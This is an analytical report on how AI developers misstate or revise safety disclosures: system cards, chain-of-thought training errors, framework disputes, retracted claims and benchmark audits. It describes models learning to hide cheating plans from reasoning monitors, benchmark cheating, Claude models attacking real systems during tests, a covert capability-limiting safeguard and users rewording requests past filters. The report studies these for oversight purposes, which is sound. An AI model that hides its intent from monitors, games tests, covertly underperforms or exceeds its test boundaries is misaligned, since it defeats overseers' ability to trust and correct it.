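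OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card came out. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it did not plan a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and published a card for them.

This is a better defence than Google's. The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art, and GPT-4.1 was not even OpenAI's most powerful model. But OpenAI had marketed it as an improvement on GPT-4o, which many businesses used. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* gives the security firm SplxAI's results from more than 1,000 simulated conversations with a financial-advice chatbot. When both models ran on instructions written for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to stray off topic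 and allow deliberate misuse. It did better after SplxAI's staff spent four or five hours writing new instructions that followed OpenAI's guidelines. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems. Still, customers deciding whether to upgrade would have wanted to know this and would have looked for it in a system card.

OpenAI also referred CyberScoop to its safety framework, which focuses testing on releases that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. The version with that passage is dated 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1's launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need such tests, and thought it better to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He objected that OpenAI had not been clear that it had backed away from its commitment.

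Google has since published some cards on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro under 19 February 2026, the day the model came out. But there was a dispute over Google's 12 February update to Deep Think, an extended-reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires fresh evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In the Midas Project watchdog group's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Google first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run additional safety evaluations.

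Gallagher infers from the release of 3.1 Pro a week later that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The jump in score from 31.1% to 84.6% is firmer evidence because it is a material increase whichever model Deep Think used. Google said it had tested the result but gave readers nothing to support that statement.

### Why grading a model's reasoning makes it less informative

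In the next case, Anthropic published its system cards on time, but there was a problem with how they described the models' training. The problem concerned the chain of thought, which is the model's written reasoning. Safety researchers value this reasoning because a model that is going to cheat often writes out its plan there, and a second model can read it and flag it.

Developers can spoil this evidence during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model cheats on 10 of every 100 programming tasks by writing code that only fools the tests, and that it mentions the plan in its reasoning every time. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches all ten. The developer then lets the grader read the reasoning too and deduct marks for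 any such plan. The model can avoid the deduction either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning the plan. The second option often scores higher, because undetected cheating still gets the marks for passing the tests. If the model ends up cheating on eight tasks and mentioning it on one, the monitor's count falls from ten to one, so the developer sees a 90% reduction in cheating although the actual reduction is 20%.

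OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. Rewards can do similar damage. If a grader gives extra marks for reasoning that sounds careful, the model learns to sound careful regardless of what it then does. For this reason, developers try to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought.

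### What Anthropic disclosed about its models' reasoning

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule, in a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for cyber defence. A technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already released to the public.

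On 5 December 2025 Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) to clarify, according to the changelog, that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Opus 4.5 is not among the models whose reasoning Anthropic later said graders had seen, so this may well have been true of that model. But "continued" suggests that Anthropic had not trained on its predecessors' reasoning either. Anthropic disclosed in its pilot risk report on Opus 4 that graders had seen that model's reasoning too, so the sentence is accurate only if the practice began after Opus 4.

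The Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, disclosed an error of this kind that had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The error that Anthropic reported in April had affected the same model and was at least 800 times as large. The February card therefore gave readers a badly mistaken idea of how much had gone wrong.

There is no sign that Anthropic knew the larger figure in February. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says the larger error had gone unnoticed for a long time. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, attributed the Opus 4 incident to Anthropic apparently not having decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid such training. So one of the three incidents seems to have come from unclear priorities and the other two from separate technical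 faults.

Redwood's complaint was about competence. It argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after the small error to prevent a repeat. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable check on future training would have taken about two weeks. It suggested having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one in a random 100 is 99.98%. For a fault in 0.01% of samples the chance is only about 1%, so Anthropic deserves less blame for missing the smaller error. Redwood admitted that it was guessing about how Anthropic organises the work.

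Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the problem openly, and wrote that doing so helped with trust. But it added that Anthropic's argument that its models were safe did not rely much on their chains of thought. Redwood therefore did not take the incidents as typical of the quality of Anthropic's safety work, and thought the company took more care over the parts that mattered most to its argument. On that view, this was a small misrepresentation by the definition used here, since the correct figure would probably not have changed a decision to release.

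Some people doubted that the error had any effect. In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader noted that Anthropic had traced it to tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reader argued that a grader for such tasks checks whether the model finished the job, so it would have ignored the reasoning. Another replied that a grader that sees a model state a plan to cheat will mark it down, even if the grader's instructions mention only the result. The reply is more convincing, at least where the grader was a language model rather than a fixed test.

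The problem continued in the next two models after Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by another commenter, graders had seen the reasoning in 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and in far fewer for Opus 4.8. The reduction made no significant difference to Opus 4.8's results on tests of hidden sabotage or of how well a monitor could follow its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls the model's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Either the exposure had done little harm, or the tests were not sensitive enough to detect it.

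OpenAI's experience shows how hard it is to tell these apart. In its criticism of Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. Soon afterwards, OpenAI built a system to scan its past training for cases where graders had seen the reasoning, and found them in several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes in part of the training. OpenAI reported that seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and that a standard measure of how easy the model was to monitor stayed about the same.

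OpenAI let Redwood examine a draft of its analysis. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and judged that it removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the models had learned to keep quiet about something like a wish for power. It could not rule out that remarks about such a wish had been too rare for their disappearance to show up in OpenAI's measurements, partly because OpenAI treats the total amount of training as a commercial secret. It concluded that the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

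Redwood's misplaced praise shows that comparing developers by the faults they admit can mislead. In April, Anthropic looked worse than OpenAI because it had found and published a fault that OpenAI also had but had not yet looked for.

### What Anthropic's changelogs corrected

Anthropic's cards also record much smaller corrections. The changelog in *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers one month and is detailed enough to check line by line.

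| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout | Identifies which version of a benchmark it used |
| 6 February | "Model card" to "system card" on one page, and capital letters in footnotes | Cosmetic |
| 10 February | Added links to a new report on the risk of sabotage by the model | Leads readers to a safety document that the card had promised |
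| 10 February | MMMU-Pro score, 70.7% to 70.6% | Negligible |
| 10 February | "All future models" to "all future frontier models" in a safety commitment | Narrows what readers can expect |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam score with tools, 53.1% to 53.0% | Three more cases of cheating by the model |
| 6 March | BrowseComp score for a single agent, 83.97% to 83.73% | Three more unintended solutions |
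| 6 March | BrowseComp score for several agents together, 86.81% to 86.57% | Eleven more unintended solutions, of which eight problems survived a rerun |

All four scores went down. Three were bound to fall because Anthropic had improved its method for detecting cheating, and better detection can only lower a score. The direction of the changes is therefore weak evidence of candour. Anthropic's decision to recheck a published score and report a fall of 0.1 points is better evidence, since hardly anyone would have noticed if it had done nothing.

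The BrowseComp figures are also consistent with each other. Losing three problems lowered the single agent's score by 0.24 points, which implies a test of about 1,250 questions. In the multi-agent version, eight of the eleven suspect answers survived the recheck, which again left three, and the score again fell by 0.24 points. Anthropic also disclosed that it marked the single agent's three answers wrong without rerunning them, and that it rechecked only the best-scoring configuration.

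None of these changes would affect a judgement about safety, but three of them were made because the model had cheated to get its answers, and that might. Safety researchers look for this behaviour, and they would learn more from a count of such cases than from the resulting tenth-of-a-point drop in the score.

The one-word change to the commitment is the entry most relevant to safety. Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to show that its models were below its threshold for automating AI research. To avoid depending on such judgements, it had promised in the Opus 4.5 card to write a sabotage risk report for later models that surpassed Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card originally described this promise as covering "all future models" above that level. Anthropic then added the word "frontier", explaining that this matched the original wording.

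The insertion made no difference to Opus 4.6, which was a frontier model and got its report on the same day. It could matter later, because AI models improve so quickly that a developer's cheap, mid-sized model may surpass its flagship of a year or two earlier. Such a model would need a report under the first wording, but the corrected wording would let Anthropic decide that it was not a frontier model and so did not need one, just as OpenAI had decided about GPT-4.1. Anthropic was right to make the two cards agree, and it listed the change with both wordings, so readers can see exactly how the requirement was narrowed.

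However, the changelog's last entry is from 6 March, so it does not include the larger chain-of-thought error that Anthropic disclosed in April in a document about another model. Someone who read only the Opus 4.6 card would have found benchmark scores correct to a hundredth of a point but would not have learned of this error, which affected 8% of the training episodes.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is dated 7 April, and the company made corrections the next day. It removed a quotation credited to Mythos Preview that Opus 4.6 had written. The quotation appeared in a section of anecdotes, and no safety conclusion depended on it. One misattributed quotation is no evidence that staff confused the two models' outputs in a test, which would be more worrying.

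Two other entries from that day matter more. In one, Anthropic corrected its account of a model welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, because the card did not reflect the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers rely on outside assessments because the developer did not write them, so an inaccurate summary by the developer undermines their purpose. In the other, Anthropic renamed an index of general ability to make clear that it had used its own variant, not the public leaderboard. The index appears in the part of the card on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said it held its conclusion on that question with less confidence than for any earlier model. A reader who mistook the index for the public one would have thought the evidence was easier to check than it was.

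The wording of a changelog also matters. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic said it had rewritten its threshold for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups produce such weapons, but it now requires that a model can functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic called this a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, replied that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross and that the policy itself correctly called the change a revision.

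Anthropic supported its description by arguing that its earlier reasons for finding models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This is true but does not answer Mowshowitz, because models below a threshold stay below it when it is raised. To show that the meaning had stayed the same, Anthropic would have to argue that any model that crossed the old threshold would also cross the new one. A model that gave significant help without replacing an expert would cross only the old one.

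### GPT-5.3-Codex: a disputed line in a safety framework

In February 2026 OpenAI also explained what an earlier commitment had meant, and whether it had broken its own rules depended on that explanation. It released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as the first to reach "High" ability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged this classification required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. Since January a California law, SB 53, had required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the allegation had legal as well as reputational consequences. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

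The dispute concerns the table row for models with High cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes two risks. Such a model could help attackers automate and multiply their attacks, and "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), it might get past OpenAI's own controls. The next column lists safeguards, one of which is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (protections against a model that works against its developer's intentions) for large-scale use inside the company. The line describing this safeguard does not mention autonomy.

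OpenAI addressed the point before the Midas Project raised it publicly. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and it promised to make future versions of the framework clearer.

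OpenAI's reading has some merit. The column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to the risks, and the only risk in the row that involves a model escaping control is the one that depends on autonomy, so it would make sense for the safeguard to depend on autonomy too.

The rest of the framework makes OpenAI's reading less likely. A separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has both long-range autonomy and High ability in any tracked area. If OpenAI is right, the line in the cybersecurity row adds almost nothing to that rule. On the critics' reading, both rules have a purpose, because models that are strong at hacking need the safeguards whether or not they are autonomous, while models with other dangerous abilities need them only if they are. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous,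 and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler agreed with him. Their reading seems to fit the wording better, although OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also reported in the card that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model, saw it continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours.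 This makes a confident denial harder to accept, though it does not prove that the model could carry out an attack without direction.

OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High ability in cybersecurity, but applied that label as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility. It could not measure autonomy well either, yet it concluded that the model lacked it. OpenAI had the safeguards that the cautious assumption about cybersecurity called for, but not those that the same assumption about autonomy would have required. It wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's work only afterwards and was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

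OpenAI disclosed all of this itself, and its critics took much of their evidence from the company's own card. A developer that wanted to hide the problem would have left out the note. But OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High classification had activated "the associated safeguards", and explained only in a much later section that one of the safeguards in that row did not apply.

If the critics are right, OpenAI departed from its framework. If OpenAI is right, the framework gave readers a false impression of its promise for almost ten months, from April 2025 until the first model for which keeping the promise would have been burdensome. The second possibility is much less serious, but it still fits the definition of a small misrepresentation. In that case, OpenAI's commitment was narrower than its published wording, as Anthropic's turned out to be when it inserted "frontier"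 five days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

No outside body was responsible for deciding which reading was correct before the model came out. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

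## Case reports: claims and policies that were withdrawn or changed

In the disputes over safety frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic each said the later wording was what they had meant all along. In other episodes, the developer accepted that its earlier words were wrong or no longer applied. Four of the six changes in the table came within days.

| Episode | First version | Later version | Time between | Who prompted the change | Did the developer mark the original? |
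|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini video, December 2023 | Gemini seems to discuss live video aloud | Google had used still images and typed prompts | One day | A Bloomberg columnist | No |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten unsolved problems | GPT-5 found solutions that others had published | Days | The mathematician who keeps the list | No, the post disappeared |
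| Anthropic's espionage post, November 2025 | "thousands of requests per second" | "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" | One day | Anthropic did not say | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic will pause if its safety measures fall behind | No promise to pause alone | 29 months | Anthropic | Yes, with a new version number |
| Claude Fable 5 safeguard, June 2026 | Hidden from the user | Users get a notice every time | One day | Researchers and developers online | Partly |
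| Anthropic's account of its cyber incidents, July 2026 | Mainly an operational failure | The models were also misaligned | About a month | Anthropic's further analysis | A later post retracts it |

### A staged demonstration and ten "solved" problems

Google launched its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, hides objects and makes hand gestures while Gemini seems to watch and reply aloud. The next day Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported that no such conversation had taken place. Google told her that it had given the model typed prompts and still frames from the footage. For a scene in which Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures, the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game.

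Google had explained this on launch day in a post for software developers, but far more people saw the video than read the post. Under the video, Google noted only that it had cut delays and shortened answers. One of Gemini's lead researchers replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what people could build. That defence covers the answers but not the apparent ability to follow live events without help, which was the most impressive thing in the video.

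OpenAI's best-known retraction concerned a claim about the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which are still unsolved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that in October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems and said they had all been open for decades.

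Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The head of Google DeepMind called the claim embarrassing, the original post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

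Reporters quoted Bloom's accusation differently. The Decoder had him calling the claim a "dramatic misinterpretation", while Nusca and eWeek both used "misrepresentation", which sounds more deliberate. "Misinterpretation" fits the facts better. Sellke's phrase was accurate, and an executive introduced the error by restating it more boldly. Weil had little to gain from a lie that the keeper of the list could expose at once. But deleting the post meant that people who had already seen it got no correction unless they came across the dispute.

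AI has since solved open problems of this kind. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Weil's claim, like the early score for o3, was wrong about the model it described, but later models soon achieved similar results.

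### Anthropic's accounts of two sets of cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty companies and government agencies and broken into a few. Its public summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), originally stated that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later and printed both wordings at the foot of the page.

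The full report that Anthropic published with the summary gave the right speed, "multiple operations per second". Somebody apparently garbled the figure while rewriting the report for general readers. If "multiple" means ten or fewer, the summary overstated the speed by a factor of at least 200.

The correction was quick and clear, but the request rate had been part of Anthropic's argument. In the full report, the company wrote that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model". A few requests per second is too fast for a person typing commands, but ordinary scanning software can do it without AI. The corrected figure is therefore weaker evidence for the conclusion than the mistaken one, although Anthropic had other evidence, including how much stolen data the model had analysed.

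Anthropic left another difference between the two documents uncorrected. It wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings" during the attacks and sometimes made up data, but wrote in the summary that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials or presented public information as secret. The difference matters for judging how useful the model was to the hackers.

Both slips made the attack look more formidable. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. LeCun was not a neutral judge, because Meta released open models itself. The slips fit his accusation, but two are too few to show a motive. Anthropic also published the accurate figures alongside the inaccurate ones, which a company trying to cause alarm would have had no reason to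 do.

Anthropic made a more consequential change to its account of some incidents it disclosed on 30 July 2026. Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests that Anthropic had meant to cut off from the internet. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted in noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

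By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* was also describing "two alignment issues". In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims only on the models' chains of thought.

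This case is near the upper limit of what counts as small. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to the test setup, and later also to the models, including Opus 4.7, which was on general release. A reader deciding whether that model was safe would have wanted the second explanation. Anthropic said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, which is a good reason to publish before finishing the analysis. But it could have published just as quickly and said that it did not yet know why the models had acted as they did.

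### What the Fable 5 safeguard did

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It said in the launch post that automatic filters would check requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a filter caught a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it, and the user would get a notice.

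*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) pointed out the next day that there was also a fourth safeguard. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as building systems that spread training over many computers or designing AI chips. Anthropic left it out of the launch post and described it only in a section of the 319-page system card.

In a passage of the original card reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and that this safeguard would not be visible to the user. Fable 5 itself kept answering, but less well than it could have. Anthropic confirmed in the revised card that the first version of the safeguard had involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman,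 2026) described the safeguard correctly, but *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly reported that Fable 5 would silently "default to a less capable model".

Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers. It could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could fine-tune a small set of the model's parameters. Anthropic did not say which of these it had used or publish examples of weakened answers.

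According to the revised card, early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic said the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress. Nobody has shown that Fable 5 planted errors in anyone's work, although critics spoke of "sabotage". Anthropic had written that the model would "still respond helpfully" and that the safeguard would have little effect on anything except its ability to help develop frontier models. But a user could not have told a deliberately mediocre answer from a genuine failure.

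Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these small percentages imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations were average users of Claude, they would account for less than 0.1% of its traffic, and the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% or more of their traffic. Companies that build AI probably use Claude more than average, which would lower that share.

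Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can keep rewording a request until a visible filter stops refusing, so such a filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard doesn't show users whether a rewording has worked. In a statement included in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it could therefore aim the safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms.

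A visible filter had real disadvantages, and Anthropic warned after the reversal that users might see more false alarms. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that if secrecy works better, it was odd that Anthropic didn't use it against hackers and makers of biological weapons, where a failure would be worse. Secrecy also stopped users from reporting mistakes. According to the essay, people working on AI safety said they were reluctant to use the model because they could not tell whether their own research would trigger the safeguard.

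The backlash began within hours of the release and included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should do the opposite.

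On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and customers who connected their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal.

The spokesperson also gave Quiroz-Gutierrez another reason for the restriction, which was that the safeguards protected an American lead in chips and the software that runs on them. In the card's section on the safeguard, both before and after the revision, Anthropic gave different reasons: it did not want to speed up developers with weaker safety measures, and its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. These reasons are all compatible, but someone who read only the card would not have known about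 the national security one.

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the card's description and recorded the change in the changelog, with a link to its public announcement. The changelog lists the edited sections and a deleted footnote about how well aligned the model was under the old safeguard. Anthropic does not mention, there or in the passage on the old version, that it had hidden that version from users. The original wording is available only on other people's websites, as is the chart that Anthropic replaced at the launch of Sonnet 5.

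The launch post was a small misrepresentation by omission, because its list of filters and promise of notices would have led readers to conclude that Fable 5 never gave weaker answers without telling them. The safeguard itself did more damage, because users who know a model may be secretly giving weaker answers have reason to doubt every disappointing one, whereas a wrong figure in a chart misleads people only about that figure. In Anthropic's favour, it had described the safeguard in a public document, which is where its critics learned about it.

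### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. That version had an exception for extreme emergencies, and from 2024 Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was already passing the same danger threshold without them. Even with these exceptions, the commitment to pause did not depend on other developers pausing too. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

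Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It added that no company could build some of the strongest protections alone, such as security against the most capable states. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

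Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. According to the revised Fable 5 card, it must now regularly publish reports on the risk from all its models, and an analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. In the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also admitted that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the model. Perhaps the best argument for the new policy is that a company that had to stop whenever it made such an admission would be under pressure not to make it.

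Critics replied that the promise existed for exactly this situation. A commitment to pause requires no sacrifice until a company has a powerful model and strong competitors, so dropping it when both arrive suggests that it would never have held. People had also relied on the promise. In October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, defended such policies as a practical way to get AI developers to stop. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the extra disclosure but worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The organisers of a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe also cited the change.

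Anthropic did not misrepresent anything by changing its policy. It announced the new version, gave reasons and kept the old text available, so this case differs from the wrong attack speed and the omitted safeguard. The change also does not show that the promise was insincere in 2023.

Withdrawing a promise, even openly, may still damage trust more than any misdrawn chart. Readers of a corrected chart get a better number, but a withdrawn promise gives them reason to doubt the company's other promises, which it may also withdraw when they become hard to keep. Candour limits the damage only in part, because readers can expect that Anthropic will probably announce the next change but can't count on a commitment lasting until they need it.

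### Two lists of broken promises

Two collections document errors and reversals of this kind. In 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman added a page of "integrity incidents" to AI Lab Watch, the website where he tracked developers' safety practices. *Artificial Guarantees*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, compares what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say with what their companies do.

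ControlAI lists what it describes as inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises, but the entries are not equally damning. One contrasts Anthropic's support for government testing and auditing with its lobbying against a California proposal for them. A company can consistently want regulation and oppose a particular bill, so this entry shows a conflict only if Anthropic's objections were a pretext. ControlAI also notes that OpenAI justified its nonprofit status as a way to stay accountable to humanity, and later told shareholders that it might become a for-profit company. OpenAI did reverse its position, but it did so openly, as Anthropic did on pausing. A third entry contrasts Anthropic's promise not to advance the state of the art with its boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". This comes closest to a broken promise, but the strength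 of the charge depends on how firmly Anthropic had made the promise.

Stein-Perlman was more cautious about what his list could show. He had wanted to compare the companies overall but gave up because he had little confidence in judgements he could not easily justify to others. When a reader remarked on how short the Google DeepMind section was, he agreed that this counted slightly in the company's favour, but added that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about Anthropic.

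He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more about safety and made more commitments, which was good but gave them more chances to be caught falling short. He knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, but he attributed this to the company never talking about safety and warned readers not to conclude that it was trustworthy.

The Fable 5 episode supports this warning. A developer that weakened its model's answers without mentioning it in a system card might have escaped criticism and would not have appeared on either list. A fair comparison would therefore have to weigh each company's faults against the number of its statements that outsiders could check, which neither list records.

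## Audits: how common the problem is

Other researchers have measured how common such lapses are by choosing a set of scores, launch posts or safety documents in advance and examining every item in it. Outsiders who repeated developers' tests mostly confirmed the published scores. The audits found bigger problems in what developers left out.

### Developers' scores against independent runs

Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 questions, match independent runs. It compared scores for one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best one that Epoch had also tested.

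| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
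| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No gap was larger than its standard error, so chance could explain each one. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

The pattern across models is slightly less reassuring, because six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven were 1.1 points higher. They exclude Mistral, which had not published a score, so its figure came from an outside evaluator whose result it endorsed. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch AI's, at least six of the seven would be above it about one time in sixteen. This evidence is too weak to show that developers' scores are biased upward, but a small bias is possible.

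The comparison also covers GPQA Diamond, a test on which scores are hard to inflate because it is multiple choice and needs no elaborate harness. On coding tests, the harness can move scores by ten points. Even so, Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to test settings but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

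### What a developer gains by publishing its best result

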